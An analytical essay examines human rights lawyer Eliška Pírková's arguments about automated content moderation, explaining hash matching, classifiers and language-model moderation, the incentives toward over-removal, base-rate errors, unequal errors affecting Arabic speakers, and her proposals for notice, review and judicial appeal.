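# Eliška Pírková on automated content moderation and upload filters

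## Pírková's work and how automated moderation operates

Eliška Pírková is a human rights lawyer who works on how governments and online platforms control what people post. Her central claim, made mostly with co-authors, is that software cannot read the context of a post and so should not decide alone whether it is legal, because the legality of most speech depends on context. In Access Now's *Automation and illegal content* (February 2020), she and Eva Simon of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe call automation necessary for handling the amount of material that users share, but object to the mistakes it makes with lawful speech.

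In 2020, Pírková was the Europe policy analyst at Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for the digital rights of people at risk. According to the Chaos Computer Club's *Speaker* page for a talk she gave that year, before joining Access Now she was a trainee at the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, where she helped research and write policy papers on terrorist content online, the effects of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights, and face recognition by public authorities. The page also lists earlier work on minority rights and an unfinished doctorate on free expression online and intermediary liability (when a company is legally responsible for what its users post). She later became Access Now's global freedom of expression lead, according to its *Eliška Pírková (Archived Bio)* page, where the latest item dates from May 2025.

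She has also advised the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes most European states and is separate from the EU. She was an independent expert on its committee on hate speech. The committee's 16 members had until the end of 2021 to write guidance for governments, according to the Council of Europe's *Full composition of the new Expert Committee on Combating Hate Speech announced*. The Council's *Committee of Experts on the Impacts of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists her as one of six independent experts on a body on generative AI and freedom of expression.

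Most of what she has argued about automation is in three texts from early 2020. The article with Simon is the shortest and most general. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, republished it nine days later with one passage changed. The original treated it as agreed that platforms should stop Islamic State recruitment videos from spreading. EDRi's *Can we rely on machines making decisions for us on illegal content?* (2020) instead objects to permanently deleting material that could serve as evidence of war crimes. The change matters because footage from an armed group can be both propaganda and evidence.

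In March 2020, Pírková and her Access Now colleague Javier Pallero published the guide *26 recommendations on content governance*, the fullest statement of her legal position. Thirteen of the recommendations concern legislation, ten concern companies' own rules, and three concern arrangements involving both governments and companies. Later that month, Pírková and Simon (2020) criticised the EU's draft regulation on terrorist content in *Misguided "solution" to terrorist content will have bad consequences for our rights*, an article first published by Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs.

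Pírková's later publication with Sampieri and Zaghdoudi, *Platform accountability* (2024), lists conditions that a state should meet before it regulates platforms at all, including independent courts, a free civil society and working data protection law. Access Now released it in January 2025. It does not change her position on automation and makes no recommendations on filters or classifiers. Its most relevant requirement is that anyone whose post a platform removes be able to challenge the decision before an independent court. In the accompanying post, *Platform accountability and human rights*, Access Now warns other countries against copying the EU's Digital Services Act without such safeguards.

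### Three ways of checking a post

In content moderation, a platform decides whether to host, remove or restrict what users post. The 2020 texts mostly treat "automated tools" as a single category, which is reasonable in a policy argument, but the tools work and fail in different ways. Suppose a journalist uploads a forty-second clip of a terrorist attack, filmed by the attacker, with a caption condemning it.

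Hash matching, the oldest of the methods, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already listed as forbidden. The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a formula computes from the file's bytes. Identical files always give identical strings, but changing even one pixel produces a completely different string, so anyone can get a forbidden clip past the check by cropping or recompressing it.

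Perceptual hashes can match altered copies of a picture because they change little when the picture changes little. One basic version shrinks a picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares, then writes a 1 for every square brighter than the average and a 0 for every other square, which gives a 64-bit fingerprint. To check a new file, the software counts the bits that differ between its fingerprint and one on the list, and reports a match if the count is no higher than some limit, perhaps 5. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more pictures that merely look alike. For video, the software can repeat the comparison on frames taken at intervals.

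For the journalist's clip, the system checks only the picture data, not the caption or the identity of the account. It returns a yes or a no, and a yes includes a pointer to the listed file that matched. Footage of a new attack returns a no because nobody has listed it yet. *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation* (Sartor and Loreggia, 2020), a study for the European Parliament, describes hashing and related techniques as reliable for identifying copies of known works. Recognising a copy does not establish whether this use of it is lawful.

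In 2017 several large platforms set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share a database of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Once one company lists a file, the others can detect it, so one company's mistake can affect the other platforms too. Pírková and Simon complain that outsiders know very little about how the companies define terrorist content for this purpose.

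A classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to belong to a category, such as hate speech, so it can assess material that nobody has listed. To build one, a company has people label a large number of posts as hate speech or not. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model converts the words or pixels of a new post into numbers and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1.

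Someone at the company has to choose a threshold for that score, and the software then removes any post that scores above it. A company may also set two thresholds, so that the software removes posts above the higher one and people review posts that fall between them.

When a company changes the threshold, it trades false positives, which are lawful or permitted posts that the system wrongly flags, against missed violations. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 100 break the rule on hate speech. With the threshold at 0.9, the software removes 80 posts, 20 of them wrongly, and misses 40 that break the rule. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.6 and keeps the same model, the software removes 300 posts, 210 of them wrongly, and misses only 10.

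An image classifier would get frames from the journalist's clip, a text classifier would get the caption, and some classifiers take both together. Each gives a score for a category, without reasons. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the post breaks the rule only if the company has checked the scores against real outcomes and corrected them. But Sartor and Loreggia point out that the "ground truth" for such systems consists of human assessments, including the labels in the training data. A high score therefore means that a post resembles those the labellers marked, and if they misread a dialect or a joke, the model can learn the misreading.

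The third method came into use after the 2020 texts. Here the platform gives a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and able to follow written instructions, the policy itself. The steps are roughly these:

1. Staff write the rule in ordinary language, with definitions, exceptions and perhaps some worked examples.
2. Software puts the rule and the post into a single input, together with whatever else the platform chooses to include, such as the caption, the preceding conversation or a description of the video.
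3. The model generates an answer in the form the instructions ask for: usually a label, often with the clause that applies and a short explanation.
4. The platform's software turns the label into an action, for instance removal or referral to a human moderator.

Changing the rule now means editing a document, whereas a conventional classifier would generally need new labels and retraining. The company still needs labelled posts to measure the model's accuracy. An exception for news reporting can be written into the policy, and the model can apply it if the journalist's caption is part of the input. This makes the method the most relevant to Pírková's claim about context. However, small changes in the policy's wording can change the label. The explanation reads like a moderator's note, but it is generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at the label. The method also takes far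 more computation per post than a hash lookup. A platform can save money by using hash matching on every file, a classifier on what remains, and the language model only on posts with doubtful classifier scores.

### Blocking, removal and two sets of rules

Any of these methods can run before or after a post appears. An upload filter is software that checks a post before publication and can block it. Sartor and Loreggia call this ex-ante filtering, and they use the term ex-post filtering for checks on material users can already reach. The March 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, shows the scale involved. The attacker broadcast it live on Facebook. Pírková and Simon report that people made 1.5 million attempts to upload some version of the video in the following 24 hours, and that Facebook blocked 1.2 million of them, or 80 per cent, before they went online. The filter did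 not stop the other 300,000 or so in time.

When a platform removes a post after a day, some readers may have saved it or may notice that it has gone. An upload that a filter wrongly blocks has had no readers, so the uploader may be the only person able to object. Pírková and Pallero cite David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, who warned in 2018 that laws requiring platforms to filter proactively would probably amount to censorship before publication.

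Moderation software can apply the law or a platform's own rules. States define illegal content, mostly in their criminal codes, while platforms write terms of service that usually forbid illegal content and much lawful content too. Facebook's rules, for example, prohibited nudity that the law may well allow, and let the company remove a post when it *believed* that the post broke a law or a policy. Twitter's terms went further and reserved the right to remove any content at any time. Sartor and Loreggia, who quote both, see nothing wrong in principle with rules stricter than the law, as long as the choices are not arbitrary, since a community may reasonably want to keep out abuse that no court would punish.

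When a platform enforces its own rules, it does not determine whether a post is illegal. A classifier trained on a company's definition of hate speech estimates whether a post fits that definition, which may differ from the one in German or French criminal law. A match in a shared hash database shows that a company once listed the file, not that a court ruled it illegal. The difference can also affect how widely a post is removed. If a post is illegal in only one country, a platform can hide it there and leave it up elsewhere, but it can remove a post worldwide for breaking its own rules.

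Pírková and Pallero call a small class of content manifestly illegal, meaning that a platform can recognise it as illegal without further legal or factual analysis. Their standard example is material showing the sexual abuse of children. In their view, most illegal content can be identified only if someone considers who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances.

The European debate started from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which a host was not liable for its users' illegal content until it had actual knowledge of it. It then had to act quickly or lose its protection. The directive also barred states from imposing a general monitoring obligation, which would require platforms to watch everything their users post. Companies could still choose to scan everything, but a host that did so might find illegal material and would then have knowledge of it. Pírková and Pallero argue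 that without clear protection for hosts that searched in good faith, this uncertainty encouraged them to remove too much. They also doubt that the ban on general monitoring could remain effective if courts or governments were free to order searches for specific items. To find every copy of one listed video, the software has to take a fingerprint of every video that anyone uploads. The EU has since adopted three laws that affect these rules, on copyright in 2019, terrorist content in 2021 and digital services generally in 2022.

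## Whether software can judge context and legality

Pírková's usual complaint about moderation software is that it is blind to context. This complaint combines three claims. The first is that the file often lacks the facts that decide whether a post is legal. The second is that software recognises patterns without understanding what they mean. The third, which she makes with her co-authors, is that an independent authority should decide legality, and this would apply even to software that never made a mistake. A better model could disprove the claim about understanding, but it would help with missing facts only if somebody supplied them.

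### Facts missing from the file

Pírková and Pallero take their legal standard from the European Court of Human Rights. In their account, the court considers the context of an expression, including who made it, how much public influence that person has, how it spread and what effect it might have. Under EU law, whether material counts as terrorist content also depends partly on its purpose. The definition quoted in Tech Against Terrorism's *Definition of terrorist content* covers material that glorifies terrorist activities, for instance by showing an attack, but excludes material shared for education, journalism, art or research.

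Suppose an armed group films the execution of its prisoners. A recruiter posts the video to attract fighters, a journalist posts it in a news report, and a war crimes archive posts it for investigators. Under that definition, the recruiter's copy is probably terrorist content and the other two are not. Juniper Downs, then YouTube's director of public policy, says in The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) that a clip of an attack may be news reporting when one user posts it and glorification of violence when another does.

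Hash matching compares only the files, so it treats the recruiter's, the journalist's and the archive's copies alike. Once a platform adds the recruiter's copy to its block list, the software will also block the other two. The company could exempt certain accounts, but then a person has judged the account in advance rather than the post.

A language model that also reads the caption and the account's history should be able to tell the clear cases apart. The recruiter praises the killers and tells viewers how to join. The journalist's account has posted news reports for years, and the archive gives a date, a place and a source. With access to the web, a model could also check whether the newspaper exists and whether anyone else has reported the killing.

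The model would still have to rely on information it can't verify. A recruiter can copy a newspaper's caption word for word and post from a stolen account. Someone who has just filmed an atrocity may upload it in a hurry, with no caption, from an account with no history, and the model then has only the violent footage to judge by. After YouTube removed large numbers of Syrian videos in 2017, a spokesperson advised activists to identify their footage as documentation of abuses and to provide context, according to Arab News' *History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017). The advice was sensible, but it supports Pírková's point, because uploaders would have to supply facts that the footage does not contain.

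A Swedish prosecution shows that a video can lack the facts needed to judge what it depicts. In 2013 the New York Times published footage of Syrian rebels executing bound prisoners. One of the rebels, Haisam Omar Sakhanh, later sought asylum in Sweden and claimed that the prisoners had been sentenced to death after a lengthy trial. As The Intercept reports, the prosecutor used the times of YouTube and Facebook posts to show that no more than 48 hours had passed between the rebels' announcement of their attack and the execution. Sakhanh received a life sentence. The court was judging the killing and not the upload, but nobody could have learned from the video alone whether there had been a trial.

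A platform could supply some of the other missing facts more easily than others. National law is fairly easy, since a model can read the criminal code of every country where the post will appear. A licence is harder, because two companies may agree by email that a singer can perform a song at one concert, and the song sounds the same with or without the agreement.

### The concert and the videos from Syria

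In their February 2020 article on automation, Pírková and Simon give two examples of context blindness, and reports from the time complicate both. They write that YouTube's upload filter shut down the stream of Ariana Grande's benefit concert in Manchester in June 2017 after wrongly flagging the show as a violation of her own copyright. Techdirt's *YouTube Takes Down Ariana Grande's Manchester Benefit Concert On Copyright Grounds* (2017) attributes the claims to Warner Music and Sony Music. Its writer only inferred that software was responsible, thinking the most likely explanation was an automatic match in Content ID, YouTube's copyright detection system. According to the tweet behind the story, reproduced in Hypebot's *YouTube Takes Down Ariana Grande's One Love Manchester Benefit Concert*, the two companies filed a takedown notice. The video was back online within two days.

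If software did interrupt the concert, it may have identified the songs correctly, but it had no information about whether the performers had permission. The case is poorly documented, but it is a reasonable example of software lacking a relevant fact and only weak evidence that software cannot interpret audio.

The removals from Syria are much better documented. Pírková and Simon attribute them to "the same automated tools", which is wrong if the concert was a copyright match, because YouTube had introduced a separate machine-learning system to find extremist and graphic videos. They put the number of lost videos in the thousands, as did the New York Times report relayed by Tubefilter's *YouTube Erroneously Removed Videos Showing Potential War Crimes In Syria, Activists Say* (2017). The true figure was far higher. Hadi Al-Khatib of the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war,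 reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and told Arab News that YouTube had closed some 180 of their channels since June. (The Intercept gives 900 as the number of closures, apparently confusing the two figures.) The Archive had recovered about 20 channels with 400,000 videos, and 150,000 more were awaiting a decision. By 2021 it had helped restore more than 650,000, according to an AFP report carried by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw.

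Software alone may not have been at fault. YouTube told the news site Middle East Eye that its system only flagged videos and that trained staff then decided what to do with them. Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'* describes the removal of one of the site's own videos, which appeared to show Egyptian soldiers carrying out extrajudicial killings. The site appealed, and YouTube replied that it had reviewed the video further and stood by the removal. If YouTube described its process accurately, its staff upheld a very large number of the software's mistakes.

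### What language models have changed

In their February 2020 article, Pírková and Simon also write that the term artificial intelligence suggests a superhuman intelligence that does not exist, "nor is it on the horizon". They describe the moderation systems of the time as statistical models that had learned to recognise patterns but had no grasp of what a user meant. They add that no perfect, unambiguous training data exists, and conclude that the ability of such systems to judge hate speech "will always be fundamentally limited".

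This was a fair description of the classifiers of 2020, but the forecast was wrong. A language model can now apply a written rule it was never trained to enforce, including the rule's exceptions, to a post whose picture and text make sense only together. Platforms can moderate posts without settling whether the model understands them in some deeper sense, but they need to know how often its answers are right, and the results on that from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

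The test most relevant to Pírková's argument concerns hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) assessed conventional classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, in several languages, including German and Arabic. GPT-5.1 was given no labelled examples. In every language, a platform that relied on software alone would either remove large amounts of non-hateful speech or miss a substantial share of hate speech. The classifiers were much better at ranking posts. They consistently placed hateful ones near the top, so moderators who started there would spend their time well. In a simulation of this arrangement, roughly 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent much of the exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the result may not hold for them.

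*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared AI models directly with people on an easier and more commercial task, deciding whether material is safe for a brand to advertise beside. It measured recall (the share of real violations that a reviewer catches), precision (the share of flags that are correct), and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are high. People had the higher F1 in every category. Google's Gemini models matched or beat them on recall in two categories, but because the models' F1 was still lower, they must have been less precise there, so a larger share of what they flagged was acceptable.

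Models built for moderation have the same trouble with real posts. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), SafePhi reached an F1 of 0.89 on a combined dataset, though its developers had also trained it on that dataset. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.74. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.89 means that for every 100 violations, the model misses 11 and wrongly flags 11 permitted posts. At 0.74, it makes 26 mistakes of each kind. Performance dropped significantly on the hate and offensive-language parts of TweetEval, a collection of English tweets.

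So these models made too many mistakes to decide alone on hate speech. That does not show they always will, and other critics of automated moderation no longer assume so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that worked with Access Now on the Digital Services Act, had warned about automated moderation since before the pandemic. In 2026 it wrote that models could become more precise and that the question was still open. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, report weaker performance outside English but note that people expect such problems to become negligible as models improve. The problem Neumann and Turk expect to last is that a written policy does not fully control how a model applies it.

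The point about training data has held up better. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under its own policy, to create a benchmark for testing models. They judged 83.7 per cent of the posts on which Bluesky's moderation service had acted to be unsafe, so they disagreed with the service, which combines people and software, on about one in six. Some of those disagreements will be Bluesky's mistakes and some may be the researchers'. A model's score on such a benchmark measures its agreement with two careful readers, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the model is right about the law.

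Those readers also worked from the text and images of the post. They did not know whether a user held a licence, so even a model that agreed with them every time could not determine this. Better benchmark results therefore do little to answer the claim about missing facts.

### Human moderators and judges

People also misjudge context, as they did in Syria before moderation was automated. YouTube used to rely partly on reports from users, and supporters and opponents of the Syrian government reported each other's channels to get them closed. Arab News reports that footage of a 2013 chemical attack near Damascus was lost this way. Facebook users complained that a Syrian activist's photographs of a barrel bomb attack were too gory, and the company removed them seven months after he had posted them. A fire at his office had already destroyed his other copies.

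Pírková and Pallero describe moderators who work to tight deadlines with little training or support, and they count human mistakes among the causes of the wrongful removals that people bring to Access Now's helpline. It is hard to see why a tired moderator with only the same information as the software would judge better.

A reviewer with time can gather more facts, for example by asking the archive who runs it or the uploader where the footage came from. That is the best reply to the objection, though platforms would find this kind of review slow and expensive. In Liberties' *Who Should Decide What We See Online?*, Pírková and Simon ask for a person to check any removal that may have been wrong. They also want users to be able to take the matter to a judge, whom they call the only person legally qualified to make the final decision.

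The comparison with a judge raises a question of authority rather than accuracy. Pírková and Pallero point out that a court is independent, must consider whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate, and makes decisions that people can appeal. A private company has other objectives. Even if software correctly predicted a court's decision in 999 cases out of 1,000, the user in the remaining case would still need someone with the authority to overrule it, and the company that runs the software is badly placed to do that.

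The burden on a legal system depends on when the judge gets involved. In the Liberties article, a judge makes the final decision after the platform has acted, which is workable. Pírková and Pallero want the judge to decide before the platform has to act. They argue that, except for manifestly illegal content, a platform should be liable only if it ignores an order from a court or another independent body. Pírková took a similar position in *The EU Digital Services Act package*, a talk she gave with Schmon in December 2020. She said one of the draft law's biggest disappointments was that platforms would continue to assess legality, but she acknowledged that her alternative would put a big burden on the courts and that many governments consider it very expensive.

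Delay is a problem as well as cost, because a threat or an intimate image can cause harm within hours and a court will rarely act that quickly. The rule would also restrict platforms less than it seems to, since a company that cannot be held liable for leaving a post up can still remove it under its own terms of service.

### The exception for child sexual abuse material

Pírková and Pallero would allow automated decisions only for manifestly illegal content that does not depend on context, such as child sexual abuse material. They would require published policies, independent assessment of the tools, a purpose that a court or similar body has approved, and human review to catch false positives. Even then, they oppose any law that obliges a platform to use the tools, because a duty to search for particular files becomes a duty to scan everything. They accept that a law may require a platform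 to restrict access to such material temporarily once somebody has reported it, as long as an independent body reviews the case promptly.

They are more permissive about a company's own rules. A platform may use automated tools to apply those rules, including to flag posts, if it is open about doing so and respects human rights. The exception therefore restricts what software may decide about the law, but still allows many uses of software that only points things out to people.

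A parent might photograph a rash on a small child's genitals at a doctor's request, and the phone might copy the picture to an online storage service. Hash matching will almost certainly not flag it, because the picture is new and isn't on any list of known abuse images. A classifier that searches for new abuse images may well flag it. Whether the picture is abusive or medical depends on who took it, for whom and why. The doctor's request would show that it is medical, but the storage service has only the photograph.

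By Pírková and Pallero's definition, then, this photograph cannot be manifestly illegal, because nobody can classify it without more information. Their exception works for known files. Once trained people have examined and listed an image of abuse, a later copy is illegal almost regardless of who posts it, and hash matching only repeats their judgment. The exception does not work for a classifier that decides by itself about images nobody has examined. In those cases, a person has to look at the image, and has to be able to hear from the parent, before the company closes an account or calls the police. But restricting automation to known files has a serious drawback. The unlisted images include the newest ones, which may show children who are still being abused.

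## Why errors lead to over-removal and fall unequally

A platform unsure about a post risks leaving up something illegal or removing something lawful, and governments mostly threaten to punish the first mistake. Pírková and Pallero argue that this makes deletion the safer choice in doubtful cases. A short deadline gives the company no time to find out whether a post is lawful, and a heavy penalty makes a wrong guess more damaging. Strict liability, under which a company answers for illegal posts whether or not it knew about them, gives it a reason to police everything. They point to Australia, which in 2019 took 48 hours to amend its criminal code so that executives could go to prison if their platforms were slow to remove extremist content. Access Now's *Guide*, a summary of the recommendations, counts imprisonment and the blocking of whole services as disproportionate sanctions. Pírková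 and Pallero think informal pressure can have the same effect. The EU's codes of conduct were voluntary, but companies knew that binding laws might follow if they disappointed policymakers.

A rough calculation, not Pírková's own, illustrates how strong the incentive to delete can be. Suppose that wrongly deleting a lawful post costs a company €1 in complaints and lost goodwill, while leaving an illegal one up costs it €99 on average, given that most such posts never lead to a fine. The company then saves money by deleting any post with more than a 1 per cent chance of being illegal. More generally, if a wrongful deletion costs C and a missed illegal post costs L, deletion is cheaper once the probability of illegality exceeds C/(C + L). Higher fines increase L and so lower that cut-off. A short deadline also leaves the company no time for the research that would have shown most of these posts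 to be lawful.

Some pressures increase C. Platforms earn money when people look at posts, and Pírková and Pallero complain that this business model rewards sensational material. Users whose posts disappear may leave, or file appeals that take up staff time. EU law also requires platforms to take freedom of expression into account. But a large platform rarely loses a customer over one deleted post, and most companies will worry more about a regulator than about an annoyed user.

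The best evidence on which pressure prevails comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Its 2025 study of the terrorist content regulation drew on interviews with 62 people in the second half of 2024: officials who apply the regulation, staff of hosting companies, and experts from universities and civil society. Several interviewees, including officials, said companies had become more responsive to informal removal requests because they knew a binding order could follow. One official said about 90 per cent of such requests led to removal and took this as a sign that the system worked. Companies also have a reason to act before any order arrives, since the authorities can require a company that has received two orders within a year to take further measures against terrorist content.

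The 90 per cent figure doesn't show how many of the removed posts were lawful. FRA collected opinions, does not present them as representative, and could not persuade some of the most relevant companies to take part. It also found that platforms often pay little attention to right-wing terrorist content, which is hard to explain if legal risk makes them delete whenever in doubt. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it has since used automated systems more selectively to reduce mistakes. The incentive argument is therefore convincing for material that the authorities watch closely, such as jihadist propaganda, but much less convincing as a general account of how platforms behave.

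### A filter that catches 99 per cent

Even a company that wants to keep all lawful posts will remove many of them if illegal posts are rare. Suppose that users publish 10 million posts and that 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are illegal. A filter catches 99 per cent of the illegal posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 9,900 illegal posts and 99,900 lawful ones. Only about 9 per cent of its flags are right, even though the filter is fairly accurate, because there are 999 lawful posts for every illegal one.

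If the company raises the threshold, the filter might catch only 80 per cent of illegal posts but wrongly flag just 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. It could instead keep the original threshold and pay people to spend five minutes reviewing each flagged post. They might clear 90 per cent of the flagged lawful posts and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the flagged illegal ones.

| | Illegal posts removed | Illegal posts left up | Lawful posts removed | Hours of review |
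|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter alone | 9,900 | 100 | 99,900 | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Original filter with human review | 9,405 | 595 | 9,990 | 9,150 |

A higher threshold and human review save the same number of lawful posts. The higher threshold costs nothing to run but leaves 1,405 more illegal posts online. Human review takes more than 1,100 eight-hour shifts.

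Real moderators get much less than five minutes per post. FRA's interviewees reported 10 to 20 seconds, and described quotas on how many doubtful cases an outsourced moderator may pass to a specialist. One expert described moderators who had used up their quota and pressed "Remove" because it was safer. At 15 seconds per post, the review in the example would take about 460 hours, but the reviewers would be unlikely to still clear 90 per cent of the lawful posts.

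If 1 million of these posts are in one language, with the same share illegal, a filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful ones flags 9,990. If the filter works less well in this language and the rate is 3 per cent, the number rises to 29,970. Three times as many of the speakers' lawful posts are then at risk, though they have done nothing differently. Because these posts are only a tenth of the original 10 million, the platform's overall false positive rate rises only from 1 to 1.2 per cent, so anyone who sees just the overall figure could easily miss the problem.

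Platforms report far better results than this imaginary filter. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compiled the figures that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 86 per cent for users' posts on YouTube to 99.8 per cent on X. Facebook reported precision of 96 per cent but recall of only 52 per cent, meaning that its systems missed almost half of violations. With Facebook's figures, the filter in the example would remove 5,200 illegal posts and only about 217 lawful ones. A company with such results mostly deletes posts when it is fairly sure, which counts against the incentive argument.

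However, companies calculate these figures themselves and against their own rules. If a rule is too broad, removing a lawful post under it counts as correct. The companies also may not be measuring the same thing, since YouTube reported recall of 0.15 per cent for users' posts and 99.96 per cent for advertisements. Even with good precision, a platform of Facebook's size can make many mistakes. Facebook reported about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in those six months. If 4 per cent were wrong, that would be almost 7 million mistakes, although many of the actions concerned accounts, and the precision figure may not apply to all of them.

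### Who bears the mistakes

Pírková and Pallero write that women, religious and ethnic minorities, people of colour and LGBTQ people often rely on platforms to find support and take part in politics, so losing a post or an account can do them great damage. They have the same concern for journalists and activists. These groups could suffer such damage even if the software made mistakes equally often for everyone. The chapter on risks contains no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups.

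It does report that Access Now's helpline handled about 311 cases related to content moderation in 2019, roughly a fifth of its work that year. Some people wanted a platform to restore a post, while others wanted it to take down harassment, impersonation or death threats. The cases are useful evidence that activists and journalists face both too much removal and too little, but the total can't be used as an error rate because it combines the two kinds of complaint and there is no count of the posts they arose from.

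FRA's interviewees widely shared the concern that some groups have more lawful posts removed, and the agency concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers were at heightened risk. Platforms rely on official lists of dangerous organisations, most of them jihadist, so a refugee who posts news from Syria or Afghanistan is more likely to mention a listed name. The same word can also mean different things in Arabic's many dialects. In 2021 Meta mistakenly put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list because it resembled the name of a listed armed group. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results.

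That example comes from a review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The Intercept (2022) reported that the reviewers found Meta ran a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic, which worked poorly, and had no equivalent in Hebrew. Error rates appeared to be higher for Palestinian Arabic, while Meta removed too little in Hebrew. The review is better evidence of unequal treatment than the interviews because the reviewers examined Meta's own systems.

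The most frequently quoted number is much weaker evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation writes in Deeplinks' *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. The figure comes from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) dates to late 2020. But MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the mistakes to human moderators. It is therefore unclear from the published accounts whether algorithms or human moderators made the mistakes, and what the 77 per cent is a share of.

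The 77 per cent figure is probably the share of deletions in some sample that were wrong. It can hardly be a share of all nonviolent Arabic posts, because Facebook would then have deleted most of what its Arabic-speaking users wrote. An error share that high would be bad, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because in the example with 10 million posts, a false positive rate of 0.33 per cent is enough to make 77 per cent of the flags wrong. Without the original document and the denominator, nobody can compare the figure with one for English or Hebrew. It is also about six years old.

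In a newer study, *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged 448 Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians that Facebook had deleted. More than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*. One post called Israel an occupying country. Another asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, a founder of Hamas, and may well have fallen under Facebook's rules against praising terrorist groups. The annotators mostly agreed that hate speech should be removed but were divided on other topics, particularly pro-Palestinian posts. Because the researchers examined only deleted Arabic posts, they could not measure how often Facebook deletes lawful posts in Arabic or whether it does so more often than in other languages.

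Arabic was still much harder to moderate than German in the 2026 hate speech simulation. A 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology report, cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, helps explain such gaps. It found that labelled data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained errors and inconsistencies, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke those languages. Arabic speakers very probably lose more lawful posts than speakers of better-served languages, but the size of the difference is unknown.

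### Abuse that stays up

Abuse also drives people off platforms, so a company that deletes less may leave minorities with less freedom to speak. Pírková and Pallero accept that harmful speech especially affects the groups they want to protect, and the helpline's requests for removal support this. In earlier research on hate speech, FRA very easily found posts attacking women by using a few keywords. In ISD's reading, the leaked Facebook papers also showed that the company failed to detect violent hate speech and terrorist content in Arabic.

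If a company only moves the threshold, it exchanges one kind of harm for the other, but a poor classifier can produce more of both. The filter that wrongly flags 3 per cent of lawful posts in one language might also catch only 70 per cent of the illegal ones, leaving 300 of the 1,000 online. Better training data and more moderators who know the dialect could reduce both numbers, and Pírková and Pallero ask platforms to invest in people with local knowledge. The objection therefore barely weakens their case for better moderation. It is a more serious problem for the procedures they propose, because some of those delay removal.

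### Notice, review and appeal

Pírková and Pallero want platforms to notify users before acting on their posts, give reasons, and let them reply with a counter-notice. For alleged defamation, the platform would forward the complaint and wait a week before removing anything. They would allow temporary blocking in urgent cases, but only for specific types of illegal content, and would let a platform skip the notice if notifying the user could endanger a criminal investigation. A week is reasonable for a dispute over a harsh restaurant review but far too long for someone whose home address is circulating with threats, so the effect of these rules depends heavily on how broadly a legislature defines urgent cases.

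A counter-notice helps only those who send one. In the example, 99,900 people would get a notice about a lawful post. If one in ten replied and the company believed them all, it would still remove 89,910 lawful posts. Some of FRA's interviewees said that people from heavily moderated communities keep quiet online because they fear drawing the attention of counterterrorism authorities. People with that fear seem unlikely to dispute a platform's decision to flag their post as terrorist, so the procedure may work worst for the people it is most meant to protect.

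Human review is also less reliable than it sounds, even when reviewers have more time than moderators get. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its draft decisions for a quality check. The check had no appreciable effect on how many cases came back after a further appeal. Moderation is different work, but the result suggests that a second review doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

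Users in the EU now have the right to appeal many removals, but they may not find it worth using. When FRA did its research, nobody had yet gone to court over a removal order under the terrorist content regulation. A post about current events is out of date long before a court rules, and the user may have to sue in another country. Outside the EU, the situation may be worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in 2026 that, according to researchers in the Arabic-speaking region, ways to get a remedy had almost disappeared.

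Pírková and Pallero also ask platforms to publish the number of appeals and their outcomes. These figures are useful, but they don't give the error rate for all removals. MPR News reports that nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed were mistakes, but the share among all Arabic takedowns could be different. People who know they broke a rule may not appeal, which would push the reversal rate above the true error rate. Other people never notice the removal, can't follow the procedure or give up, so any mistakes in their cases aren't counted.

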